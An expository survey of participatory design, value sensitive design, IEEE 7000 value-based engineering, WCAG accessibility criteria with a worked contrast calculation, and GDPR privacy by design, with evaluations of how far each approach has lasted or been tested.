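| School and local government systems, Germany | Software was still running years later, without depending on the people who had started the work. |
| Systems for planning offices and a hospital, Norway | One program sold unexpectedly well to town planning departments. Other hospital departments still wanted another a decade later. |
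| User-controlled prototyping, Sweden | The equipment went when the project ended, and the traditional organisation of work soon returned. |
| Support for secretaries, a Canadian university | After a strike, the university gained a training programme modelled on the project, but it still relied on the project's original organiser. |

The programs in the table lasted better than the participation did. An office can keep running a useful program with little further help from its designers, but participation takes working time every week, and someone has to organise it.

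The evidence has weaknesses that tend to make the projects look better than they were. The answers came from the researchers who had run the projects, those with bad news may have been less likely to reply, and Clement had led the Canadian project himself. The finding that participation stopped is more credible, since the researchers had nothing to gain by reporting it.

Clement and colleagues give several reasons. Most projects had short-term aims and lost their funding and equipment when the researchers finished. The projects were small and had little connection with senior managers, who rarely took part directly. Even sympathetic local unions could be isolated, as Kensing found when the central union office took little interest in his results. Clement and colleagues thought organisational inertia and resistance mattered most.

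Another problem was that researchers started almost every project and led all of them, and users often deferred to them. One user in the Swedish project told the researcher, Siv Friis, "you are the expert, so who are we to dispute your decisions". A group that depends so heavily on a visiting expert will struggle to set its own aims after she leaves.

In the Norwegian cases where researchers had made lasting participation a main goal, local work continued, though sometimes in ways they had not expected. Clement and colleagues advised others to hand the organiser's role to users gradually and to make sure people outside the group, including managers, cared whether the project survived. But the reviewers warned that if only managers valued the project, they might use it just to extract workers' knowledge.

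### Three arenas for participation

A project can do everything well and still have no authority over what happens next. Gärtner and Wagner (1994), in *Systems As Intermediaries*, explain this by distinguishing three arenas in which people can take part in decisions about technology:

- **The project.** Users and designers work directly with each other on a particular system and the work around it. They settle most conflicts by talking.
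- **The company.** Managers and workers' representatives agree on general rules for developing systems, such as who receives information and which issues they have to discuss.
- **National law and agreements.** Unions, employers and the state set the framework for relations at work, including the rights that representatives can use in a company.

Companies often treat a participatory project as a pilot and suspend some of their normal rules while it lasts. For example, the staff and designers of a shared calendar might agree that it will show managers only whether a person is free. Unless this becomes a company rule, the agreement may end with the pilot. A new manager can later buy an extension that counts meeting hours, perhaps without knowing that anyone ever objected. A company agreement could require the manager to consult the staff first, and national law would help determine whether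 they could enforce it.

Success in one arena does not guarantee success in the others. At *Aftonbladet*, UTOPIA had a design and an agreement with the supplier, but no agreement with the newspaper's managers about how people would work. The Norwegian nurses had a program they liked but too little influence in the hospital to get the computer repaired. Gärtner and Wagner also mention the opposite case, innovative laws that nobody uses.

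In one of their two case studies, workers' representatives set out to connect the arenas. In 1989, a German insurance company with about 1,700 employees was introducing and redesigning many computer systems. Its elected shop stewards had negotiated agreements on data protection, but these had aroused little interest among staff. A survey found strong discontent in a unit of about 350 people, who complained of heavy workloads, routine tasks and computer problems. The stewards and employees from the unit then set up a working group with help from outside consultants.

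German reunification gave the stewards an unexpected advantage. The company needed a lot of overtime, which required the stewards' consent. Under this pressure, it agreed to extra staff and a training programme, and it officially commissioned the group to write guidelines on work and systems design. The group met 30 times and produced a detailed programme for change. The managers ignored part of it and set up their own working group, and the stewards felt they had failed.

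The company later reorganised the unit under new managers, who introduced teamwork and more varied jobs. Gärtner and Wagner conclude that the stewards seem to have widened the range of issues open to participation. That may be right, but the new managers might have made the same changes without the group's programme. The agreement on staff and training is better evidence of the stewards' influence, because they could withhold something the company needed.

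In the second case, an Austrian service company with 4,000 employees planned to replace its personnel software. By law, the company needed the shop stewards' consent on several data protection issues before using such a system with real data. A small group of stewards and consultants, paid for by the unions, worked for almost two years and negotiated agreements on several smaller systems, including one that used telephones to monitor whether people were at their desks.

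Both sides exploited unclear points in the Austrian law, such as at what point a company has "introduced" a system. The law gave the stewards little influence over a design until the company was ready to use it. They could therefore restrict monitoring, but they would have found it harder to propose a different kind of system early on. Scandinavian researchers had turned from bargaining to design in the 1980s because of the same weakness.

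### Process and outcome

More than twenty years after his dispute with Kraft and Bansler, Kyng had come close to their view that designers had kept participatory design's techniques but lost its political aim. In 2018, Bødker and Kyng compared current participatory design to the sociotechnical approach that the Scandinavian researchers had rejected in the 1970s. Bansler and Kraft had made the same comparison in 1994.

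One of their main complaints is that researchers pay too much attention to the process and too little to its results. They cite Ellen Balka, who argued that researchers had forgotten to ask how participation affected technology, working practices and democracy at work. Halskov and Brodersen Hansen studied research papers on participatory design and similarly found more about participants' experiences than about the resulting product. Iversen and Dindler found little concern for keeping relationships and networks going after a project.

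To find out whether the calendar project shifted any power, a researcher could record what managers can see before the project, three months after it and two years after it. She would also need to know whether staff had changed a setting or stopped a new feature without her help. Participants' enjoyment of a workshop is a poor substitute for this evidence. Collecting it would take little technical skill, but she would need access to the company long after most research grants have run out.

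Users may also have good reason to lose interest. Bossen and colleagues describe most user involvement as a one-way process in which designers collect requirements from people, test products on them and deliver the system. Even a long and serious commitment on both sides does not guarantee that users will benefit. Bødker and Kyng add that people often experience participation as extra work unrelated to their own goals.

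### Small issues and big issues

Bødker and Kyng think the field has turned to small issues, such as products that users like, and away from whether people can control the technologies that affect their lives. They criticise researchers for favouring brief collaborations and agreeable communities, avoiding serious conflict, and having low technological ambitions. Like Bjerknes and Bratteteig before them, they see politics being reduced to the ethical question of how researchers should treat the people in the workshop.

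Bødker and Kyng's point about ambition goes against the usual advice to start with simple tools that everyone can use. Many projects now involve 3D printers or small electronics kits, but they doubt that these give people much control over software. Meanwhile, companies such as Facebook, Uber and Airbnb build systems that affect work and social life on a huge scale. Bødker and Kyng want researchers to develop working alternatives with partners who expect to gain something important, and to take those partners' side in conflicts.

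The Health Information Systems Program is one of the examples that give them hope. It began in 1994 as a pilot in three health districts of Cape Town. It aimed to provide useful health data on all citizens, whatever their race, and to help local health workers use the data themselves. Two provinces adopted its software in 1997 and 1998, and it became South Africa's national system in 1999. Other countries, including India, Kenya and Vietnam, later piloted or adopted it. By 2017 the South African organisation had more than 50 full-time staff, and the University of Oslo hosted development of the core software.

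This project lasted because it acquired permanent staff, training courses and support from public authorities, which most of the projects in the 1992 review lacked. It first concentrated on community information and grassroots health committees, but after local elections in 1995 disrupted this work, it turned to information systems inside the Department of Health. There is therefore much better evidence that the software survived than that residents gained any more power over their health services.

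A second example, FabLab@school.dk, introduced workshops with digital tools into Danish schools. It involved an estimated 12,000 pupils and 1,160 teachers in 44 schools, either directly or through teaching that used its findings. Ten schools set up their own workshops within two years. The researchers dealt with six levels of authority in the education system, and the project became involved in developing a national elective course. In Gärtner and Wagner's terms, the work reached well beyond the single project. The participation figures do not show whether pupils or teachers gained any control over the technology in their schools. Bødker co-wrote some of the research on the project, so her assessment is not independent.

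Björgvinsson and colleagues propose that participatory designers instead try to turn hostility into constructive argument. They draw on the theorist Chantal Mouffe's concept of agonism, in which opponents keep disagreeing but accept each other's views as legitimate. Bødker and Kyng doubt that this will work when one side would have to give up power or money, and they object that it allows researchers to avoid taking sides. The managers at *Aftonbladet* could buy the system and keep the old organisation of work without having to argue constructively with anyone.

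But taking sides is harder when the weaker party is divided. If UTOPIA's researchers had brought the perforator typists, whose jobs were at risk, into the laboratory with the typographers, they would have needed a way for the two groups to disagree and still work together.

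## Can other designers repeat the methods?

Only a few published projects have used all of value sensitive design to develop a technology, and many of them leave out details that another team would need to repeat the work. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) found 17 such projects from 1996 to 2016. The founders published a guide to their methods in 2017. Spiekermann later helped write an engineering standard, IEEE 7000, that sets out the steps in much more detail. Designers can follow both, but there is still little evidence about how the finished products affect the people who use them.

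### Seventeen complete projects

Winkler and Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, searched four online research libraries for papers with "value sensitive design" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added the papers listed on the founders' website. This gave them 229 papers, of which they could read 219. They sorted these by what each paper did:

| What the paper does | Papers |
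|---|---:|
| Belongs to a related field and uses none of the three investigations | 106 |
| Only works out what particular values mean | 63 |
| Contributes to a single method | 22 |
| Proposes an extension of the approach | 11 |
| Develops a technology using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations | 17 |

The 17 projects include the Mozilla cookie sidebar, a travel aid for blind and deaf-blind bus passengers, a GPS tracker for people with dementia and a health information system in Africa. Only four teams reported moving back and forth between the investigations. This gap is serious because the cookie team discovered the need for minimal distraction only when it returned to its definition after testing prototypes.

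Eleven of the 17 teams described their empirical methods well enough for others to repeat them. Only three explained how they had identified the stakeholders, and seven gave demographic details of their participants. Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how any team had arrived at its definitions of values. Seven teams recognised that values might conflict, but value dams and flows was the only structured method anyone proposed for dealing with such conflicts.

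Someone repeating such a project with an office calendar might therefore be able to copy the interview questions, but she would probably not know why the first team interviewed office staff and left out the clients whose names appear in the appointments, or why it defined privacy as it did.

Value sensitive design did not necessarily fail in the other 202 papers. A careful study of one value can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a new product. Teams may also have iterated without reporting it, especially in short conference papers, and companies that use the method may never publish their work. Winkler and Spiekermann counted what the papers reported and did not test whether the products supported the intended values.

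Both reviewers also had a reason to find the existing methods incomplete, because they had been working on IEEE 7000 since 2016. But they list all 17 projects, so anyone can check how they classified them.

Their list also helps show whether people outside the founding group have reused the approach. Friedman or Borning co-wrote nine of the 17 papers, including three of the four that reported going back and forth. Neither co-wrote the other eight, although one of those describes Janet Davis's household indicators, which built on the founders' UrbanSim. So outsiders had used the complete method by 2016, but far less often than the thousands of papers that mention it might suggest.

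### Fourteen methods

In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues describe 14 methods that value sensitive designers invented or substantially adapted. They preferred methods that several projects had used. The methods can be grouped by what designers do with them:

| Purpose | Methods |
|---|---|
| Find out who and what is at stake | Stakeholder analysis; value source analysis, which separates a project's stated values from those of its designers and stakeholders |
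| Learn what people value | Interviews; value scenarios; value sketches; mock-ups, prototypes and field trials; questions that vary the scale of a technology; prompts for rethinking a design |
| Analyse values and choose between options | Coding manuals; long-term fieldwork; the model for informed consent online; value dams and flows |
| Widen the range of solutions | Designing a technology together with the policies or laws around it |
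| Several of these purposes | Envisioning Cards |

Some of these methods are easy to copy. In one, researchers varied the scale of a technology by asking people how comfortable they would be if others could search public records by state, city, neighbourhood, home address or full name. Another team could ask the same questions elsewhere and compare the answers.

A coding manual is a set of rules for sorting what people say in interviews. Each category has a label, a definition and usually up to three sample answers. The manual for the study of cameras in a public plaza is 36 pages long. A second researcher could use it to sort the same interviews, and any disagreement between the two researchers would show where the rules were unclear.

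### How to use a value scenario

A value scenario is a short story about a technology that may not exist yet. The writer considers indirect stakeholders, what happens when many people use the technology, and how its effects build up over time. Ordinary design scenarios focus on a product's features and the moment of use.

The team behind the phone safety app for parents and teenagers wrote roughly 20 value scenarios before it studied real families. In one, a father named Paul hears that a colleague secretly reads her daughter's messages with an app called PhoneTracker. She tells him that parents who don't use it are negligent. Paul installs it on his son Ben's phone, finds nothing wrong, and learns a lot about Ben's friend Jon. Then Ben catches him looking, and their relationship never fully recovers.

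If the designers had tested only whether Paul could operate the app, they would have learned nothing about Jon, who never agreed to let Paul read his messages. They would also have missed the pressure on other parents once such apps become normal.

Jill Woelfer and her colleagues later asked homeless young people, and others who dealt with them, to write the stories themselves, describing how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wanted to record police officers who harassed him. Another wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because someone who calls the police about a crime might be beaten up for it later.

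Daisy Yoo and her colleagues then used these stories in design workshops with homeless young people, service providers and police officers:

1. The participants made a model of a phone that might help keep a homeless young person safe.
2. They received 11 of the stories and chose one.
3. They considered how their phone would work in that situation.
4. They wrote down what they would change, or why no change was necessary.

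Another team could repeat the workshop from these instructions without help from the founders, and the written answers would show which story had led to which change. But a different group would choose different stories, so it would end up with different requirements and a different phone. The instructions also give no way to choose between a phone that makes it easy to call the police and one designed for people who are afraid to call them.

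### The Envisioning Cards

The Envisioning Cards are a set of 32 cards that designers can use to think about stakeholders, time, values and how widespread a technology might become. Each card has a title and a picture on one side, and a short explanation and a design activity on the other.

One card is about reappropriation, which means using a technology for something its designers did not intend. A team working on the shared calendar might draw this card and realise that managers could use the appointments to count each employee's meeting hours. The card makes it easy to start this discussion, but the team would still have to turn its conclusion into a requirement.

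Friedman and colleagues do not think any checklist could be enough. They write that skilled practice "defies easy written description" and that designers have to learn it through experience. This may well be true, but it makes failures hard to interpret. If a team follows the instructions and produces a poor design, the founders could blame the team's lack of skill, and critics could blame the method.

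### Learning from failed projects

Friedman and Pieter Vermaas took up this problem after the 2016 workshop on the future of value sensitive design, in their part of the agenda that Friedman and colleagues published in 2021. They explain that the early projects were meant to prove that designers could account for values at all. By that standard, the cookie project succeeded.

Some researchers now want to know how well value sensitive design works and what effects it has. They propose a shared collection of successful and failed projects, since design researchers usually publish only successes. Without the failures, nobody can estimate how often the approach will lead to a better product. Researchers could also apply it where ordinary methods have failed, or find out whether stakeholders prefer its results to those of a standard design process.

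Another workshop group, which included Spiekermann, wrote about using the methods in industry. They wanted guidelines for every stage of system design, a clearer way to derive requirements from values, and defined responsibilities within a company. They also asked whether companies might need a chief value officer. IEEE 7000 addresses most of these requests.

### How IEEE 7000 works

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, began work on the standard in 2016. According to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group replied to more than a thousand comments over three ballots. IEEE approved the seventh draft on June 16, 2021, and international standards bodies have since adopted it.

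The approach that the standard sets out is called value-based engineering. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain it with examples from their own case studies. A specialist called a value lead guides the team through these steps:

1. **Describe the system and its setting.** The team drafts an account of how the system will operate and studies where people will use it.
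2. **Collect values.** The team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives answer three questions. Which values would the system help or harm if many people used it? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which principles do the team members consider important enough to preserve in society? These come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team can add a question from a local philosophical or spiritual tradition.
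3. **Organise them.** The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy. Under each, it lists value qualities, the particular forms the value takes, such as no unauthorised recording. It then consults the law and philosophical literature for qualities that the stakeholders missed.
4. **Rank the core values.** Executives and stakeholder representatives apply seven criteria. They consider, for example, whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking.
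5. **Write ethical value requirements.** These state what the organisation or the system must do to support each value quality, if possible with a threshold that somebody can test.
6. **Add controls.** The team asks what could prevent each requirement from being met and designs a feature to counter each threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do.

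The team numbers the entries and records them in a value register. An auditor can trace a feature back to the value it is meant to protect. IEEE presented the standard partly as a traceable way for companies to meet regulations with ethical aims.

A register for the shared calendar might contain these invented entries:

| Part of the register | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Colleagues cannot see why someone is away |
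| Ethical value requirement | Staff can hide an appointment's details in one step, and nine out of ten new users manage this without help |
| Threat | A reporting program copies the full appointments |
| Control | The calendar gives other programs only free and busy times |
| Organisational measure | Managers agree not to demand descriptions of private appointments |

The register connects values to requirements, as a value hierarchy does, but it also lists what could go wrong and what the company has to do outside the software.

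A tester can check the setting, the success rate of new users and the data that other programs receive. Passing these tests would not show that the company had chosen the right requirements or ranked its values well. IEEE 7000's drafters write that the standard "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical", because much depends on the people who use it.

### Tests of the elicitation step

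Spiekermann and Winkler want value leads to keep lists of values away from the people they question, because such lists can influence the answers. They report a comparison between student groups that studied an indoor tracking system for older customers of a fashion shop. A group that had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue. A group that had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers concluded that helpfulness was the system's most important value. The customers cared less about privacy if they could get help quickly in return.

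The comparison supports talking to customers, but it is weak evidence that the list caused the difference, because only the second group is reported to have visited the shop. To separate the effect of the list from that of the visit, researchers would have to send both groups to the shop and give the list to only one.

Besides the customers' answer, the company has to consider laws and existing ethical guidelines when it ranks the values. These could move privacy back up, perhaps above helpfulness. A list of accepted values therefore still influences the ranking, but only after the stakeholders have given their views.

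The three questions produce a lot of material. In three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Innovation management students who analysed a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. Spiekermann and Winkler say that their approach finds ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development methods.

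A longer list is useful if it contains a serious harm that the engineers would have missed, but it may also contain many trivial or unlikely ones. The totals do not show how many of the harms would have occurred. To find out, researchers would have to follow the product after its release.

*A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023) reports an experiment on the next stage, turning stakeholders' expectations into system requirements. Participants who worked from values produced fewer functional requirements, which state what a system must do, than those who worked from goals or user requirements. Both differences were statistically significant. Fewer requirements are not necessarily worse, but the result suggests that starting from values may not give programmers more to build.

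Winkler also points out that nobody has built the same software in parallel using different value frameworks. Companies have little reason to pay for a product twice, but without such a comparison it is hard to know whether IEEE 7000 gives better results than value sensitive design, or than a good team using neither.

### Who has used the standard?

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) lists the telemedicine start-up as one of four test cases for value-based engineering. Its managers had already settled the purpose of the business when the analysis began, which made them less willing to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that companies should begin the analysis as early as possible. The advice is sensible, but the case also implies that a company can complete much of the process and then disregard its most inconvenient findings.

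The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform was more favourable. He told Spiekermann in an interview that the approach changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. He thought it directed attention to stakeholders instead of the founders' own ideas. However, Spiekermann had helped to create the approach, and the officer's approval does not show that the platform's users were better off.

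Changes on that scale are also expensive. A company may have to rebuild its software or drop suppliers that will not let it inspect their systems. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that some investors will not want to pay for this.

The encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering* lists several later uses of the approach. The City of Vienna included its citizen platform, Mein Wien, in an evaluation, a training provider assessed the introduction of new business software, and researchers examined the ethics of cultured meat and seafood. People have therefore used the approach beyond its original test cases, though partly to assess technologies rather than to build them. There is little public evidence about whether any resulting product worked better for the people affected.

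Winkler doubts whether ordinary companies can staff such a project. A value lead needs to understand engineering, management and ethics and be good with people, and it is unclear where companies would find or train someone like this. The value lead also helps to identify values, rank them, negotiate compromises and document the outcome. Winkler thinks this combination of tasks gives the value lead too much power and is therefore dangerous. His criticism carries some weight because he served on the working group and wrote his thesis under Spiekermann's supervision.

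The speed of software development is another obstacle. Many software companies use agile development, in which small teams release working software in short cycles and write little documentation. IEEE 7000's drafters say the standard is compatible with agile development, but Winkler knew of no proposal for combining the two. Value sensitive design has a looser structure, which makes it easier to adapt to agile work, and researchers have done so. Winkler warns them not to let the short cycles crowd out the ethical analysis.

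### What helps designers take up values

Katie Shilton observed engineers at an American university laboratory that developed phone-based sensing software. She used the term "values levers" for working practices that get a team to discuss values and treat them as design criteria. In one such practice, engineers tested the software on themselves. An engineer who sees a map of everywhere she went last week will more easily understand why users might want to delete theirs.

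Two recent studies examine how professional designers deal with values when they plan AI products. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) built 24 cards that combine values with possible harms, along with a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecasting and generating. They started from the Envisioning Cards but wanted designers to place conflicting values and harms side by side, not just identify them.

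The researchers first showed the toolkit to 30 designers in two videos. On a scale from 1 to 7, the designers gave it an average of 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six were reluctant to leave their usual software to visit a separate website, so the researchers moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

They also removed a slider for rating each value from 1 to 7. Of the 30 designers, 21 had questioned it, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. Removing it is compatible with IEEE 7000, whose users try to write measurable requirements, because those requirements use numbers for a different purpose. A requirement such as "nine out of ten new users can hide an appointment" gives a programmer something to test, which a score for "trust" does not. Designers probably need to discuss what trust means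 for their product before they can write such a requirement.

Twelve designers then used the revised toolkit for a design task of about 45 minutes. One had planned an AI system that would detect stress in students and automatically suggest breaks. After putting the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, the designer realised that the system would take a choice away from the student, and restructured the idea. Another had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood, and added a shared feed so that residents would still have something in common.

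Designers who found the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who found them later. This fits the common advice to consider values early, but the researchers did not assign people to see the cards early or late. Designers who found the cards early may have been more willing to change their minds anyway, and they had more time left to make revisions. No comparison group did the task without the toolkit, and nobody built the products.

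For the second study, *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to choose one value and use generative AI to develop an AI product around it. The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at explaining how the product would fulfil their chosen value. A designer who had chosen autonomy, for example, might quickly object to a feature that makes decisions for people but struggle to describe one that helps them make their own.

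This suggests teams may find it easier to begin with harms, as when they list threats under IEEE 7000. But a product without obvious harms may still do little to support the value its designers started with.

A designer's position in a company can matter more than the toolkit. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues cite research showing that companies often bring designers into AI projects after deciding what the system is for. A designer who joins the calendar project at that stage might be able to make the weekly count of meeting hours less intrusive, but probably couldn't get it removed.

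## Have any human values become testable standards?

Engineers now work with two human values, equal access for disabled people and privacy, in forms that outsiders can at least partly test. Web accessibility has detailed pass-or-fail criteria backed by law, though nearly all popular websites still fail. The law also imposes a broad duty to protect privacy, but compliance is hard to check. Privacy has a precise mathematical definition as well, which the law rarely requires anyone to use. The accessibility criteria, the privacy duty and the mathematical definition all originated outside value sensitive design and participatory design.

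### From equal access to pass or fail

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads the text on a page aloud. If an online shop marks its checkout button only with a picture of a basket, the program has nothing useful to read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999 to prevent such problems.

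Since 2008, W3C's web accessibility guidelines have had a structure much like a value hierarchy. The top level has four principles: people must be able to perceive a page, operate it and understand it, and it must work reliably with different software. Each principle has guidelines, such as providing text alternatives for images. The guidelines have success criteria, which *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021) describes as "testable statements". Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA, and a page that meets all the A and AA criteria conforms at level AA, the level that laws usually require.

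The criteria in WCAG 2.2 do not depend on a particular technology. W3C keeps the programming advice in separate documents, so it can update the advice without changing the standard. In October 2025, WCAG 2.2 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 40500:2025. According to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025), this makes it easier for more countries to adopt.

### Two greys on white

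The contrast criterion shows how far W3C has taken this approach. Normal text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, and large text at least 3 to 1. The formula is:

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance, or brightness, of the lighter colour, and L2 is that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives the highest possible ratio, 21 to 1.

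Suppose the shared office calendar shows past appointments in grey on white. The designers choose the grey that web developers write as #767676, in which red, green and blue each have the value 118 out of 255. W3C's *Technique G18* sets out the calculation:

1. Divide 118 by 255, which gives 0.4627.
2. Convert this screen value to actual brightness: ((0.4627 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1812.
3. Combine the three colours as 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue. In a grey all three are equal and the weights add up to 1, so the luminance is 0.1812.
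4. Compare it with white: (1 + 0.05) / (0.1812 + 0.05) = 4.54. The text passes.

The next lighter grey, #777777, has the value 119. Its luminance is 0.1845 and its contrast ratio is 4.48, so it fails. Testers may not round up, so even 4.499 is too low. WebAIM's *Contrast and Color Accessibility*, a guide from an accessibility group in Utah, notes that web designers commonly use this grey.

A standard needs a cutoff, even if hardly anyone could see the difference between a grey that just passes and one that just fails. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains why the minimum contrast between text and its background is 4.5 to 1. Older display standards recommended at least 3 to 1 for people with ordinary vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, need roughly 1.5 times as much contrast, which raises the minimum to 4.5 to 1. The same reasoning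 for 20/80 vision gives about 7 to 1, which W3C requires only at level AAA.

So setting the required contrast ratio meant deciding which readers the text has to serve. W3C expects people with poorer sight to use software that increases the contrast, which is reasonable if they have it and know how to use it. The formula also ignores the shape of the letters. A very thin font can pass and still look faint, because the browser may draw it in a paler colour than the designer specified.

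### Who made accessibility a duty

Disabled people had organised long before the web existed. In 1973 the US Congress banned discrimination against them in federally funded programmes, but the government delayed the rules that would put the ban into effect. In 1977 disabled activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks, and the government signed the rules. Congress later required federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. In 2006 the National Federation of the Blind sued the retailer Target because blind customers could not use its website, and Target settled for $6 million in 2008.

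The European Disability Forum, an umbrella body for disabled people's organisations, campaigned for years for the European Accessibility Act. The Act has applied since 28 June 2025 and covers online shops, consumer banking, e-books, smartphones, ticket machines and other products and services. Very small service companies are exempt, and others can claim that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. The Act describes accessibility in general terms, and companies turn to a European standard, EN 301 549, for the technical detail. That standard incorporates WCAG, as van der Hiel notes in W3C's press release on the ISO standard.

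The Act also requires member states to let public bodies or associations take legal action on behalf of consumers. In July 2025 two French disability associations gave formal notice to four supermarket groups over their online shops. A single customer who found the shops unusable might have gone elsewhere, but the associations could use an existing list of criteria to describe what was wrong.

Governments can extend the duty through what they buy. New Zealand's draft standard for its agencies would require every technology contract to include accessibility. McSaveney (2026) points out in *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* that this would reach private software companies that the standard does not otherwise cover. The UTOPIA researchers had no such leverage over the managers of *Aftonbladet*.

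### Most pages still fail

Every February, WebAIM runs an automatic test on the home pages of the million most popular websites. In 2026 the test found at least one WCAG failure on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% the year before. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51. According to McSaveney, 83.9% of the pages had text with too little contrast, the most common failure, which a designer can fix by changing a colour.

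The failure rate had fallen every year since 2020. The increase returned it to its 2024 level, only slightly below the 97.8% that Ott's *this still not for everyone* lists for 2019, the first year of the count. WebAIM thinks larger and more complex pages, ready-made software components and AI-assisted coding are likely causes. But the test examines finished pages, so it cannot show how developers wrote them.

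Online shops do no better. For *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) tested 59,400 product pages in summer 2026, a year after the European Act took effect. About 96% failed at least one automatic check, and 64% had a failure that the software rated critical. Many of these shops may not sell to Europeans, so the figures don't measure compliance with the Act.

WebAIM (2025) found an average of 19.6 accessibility errors on pages with American government addresses, less than half the overall average. Legal duties may explain the difference, since federal agencies have had to provide accessible technology for decades. But government pages may also have fewer advertisements and simpler layouts, and WebAIM does not identify the cause.

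One achievement of the standard is that it makes a count like this possible. By contrast, nobody can say what percentage of websites respect their users' autonomy, or whether that percentage rose last year.

### Barriers that the criteria miss

A page can pass an automatic test and still be useless to a blind person. WebAIM's software can detect that an image has no description, but a developer can satisfy that check by typing the word "image". In the 2025 count, 13.4% of the image descriptions were questionable or repetitive.

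Human testers can apply the criteria that software can't, but they often disagree, even when a criterion is written to be testable. In one experiment, 22 experts and 27 less experienced evaluators applied WCAG 2.0 to web pages. For half of the criteria, they did not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the real problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms.

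In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues examined how well the WCAG 2.0 criteria matched the difficulties people had. They watched 32 blind people carry out ordinary tasks on 16 websites, such as booking concert tickets or finding an exhibit in a museum. Ten people tried each site. The participants encountered 1,383 problems, and the criteria covered only 50.4% of them.

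Many of the problems that no criterion covered concerned where things were. People followed a link and didn't find what they expected, or eventually found it somewhere that made no sense to them. These two categories made up 13.5% of all the problems. Power and colleagues argue against dismissing them as poor usability rather than inaccessibility, because disabled people have to be able to use the web, and blind people rate the problems they share with sighted people as more severe.

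In 8.4% of all cases, the website had already applied the relevant criterion and the person still had trouble. For example, the lowest level of conformance allows a website to provide a written description of a video, but some participants rejected this because they wanted a spoken description they could listen to along with the video.

On the one website that met every criterion, including those at level AAA, the ten users still had 51 problems. On Ticketmaster's site, which violated 35 criteria, they had 198. Across the other 15 sites, people tended to have more problems on sites that violated more criteria, so WCAG does measure something that matters to users. But sites that conformed at some level did not have significantly fewer problems than those that failed. With only 16 sites, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also left out people with other disabilities,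 and W3C has added criteria since.

Earlier research found similar gaps in the first version of the guidelines. Britain's Disability Rights Commission had people with many kinds of disability try 100 websites, and the guidelines did not cover 45% of the problems they reported.

Some barriers lie outside the criteria because a different law encourages them. In a comment on WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*, a volunteer who adapts computers for disabled people complains about cookie consent pop-ups. A person who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button has to do it again on almost every new site, even if each pop-up meets the contrast criterion.

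### Privacy by design becomes law

Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, developed the idea of privacy by design in the 1990s. She later set it out in seven principles: prevent problems instead of repairing them, make privacy the default, build it into the design, avoid trading it against other goals, protect data from collection to deletion, be open about how the system works, and respect the user. Privacy commissioners from around the world endorsed the idea in 2010.

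The seven principles are hard to apply partly because they are so general that few people would object to any of them. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), by the computer scientists Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, argues that such principles are too vague to guide engineers, who should begin by minimising the data a system collects. For example, a device in a car can calculate road tolls and send the authorities only the total, with cryptographic evidence that the calculation is correct, rather than a record of every journey. It is much easier to test whether location data leave the car than whether a system meets a principle such as "respect the user".

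Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, made privacy by design a legal duty in 2018. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the law's principles into effect, both when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. In choosing these measures, it must consider the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risks to people. By default, it may process only the data necessary for each purpose.

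Suppose an inspector applies this to the office calendar. The company says it shows everyone's appointments in full because teams need to coordinate their work. The inspector must decide whether the descriptions are necessary for that purpose, whether a free-or-busy display would be enough, what the change would cost and how serious the risk is. Another inspector might reach a different conclusion from the same facts. The answer can also change as the state of the art advances, even if the software stays the same. This flexibility keeps the law current, but it prevents a designer from finding out in advance whether the calendar passes.

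The part about defaults is easier to check, because anyone can open a new account and look at the settings. In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default. The commission's earlier fine of €265 million against Meta, Facebook's owner, depended more on judgement. Outsiders had used Facebook's friend-finding tools to match phone numbers with profiles, and data on about 533 million people had appeared online. The commission decided that Meta's safeguards had been inadequate.

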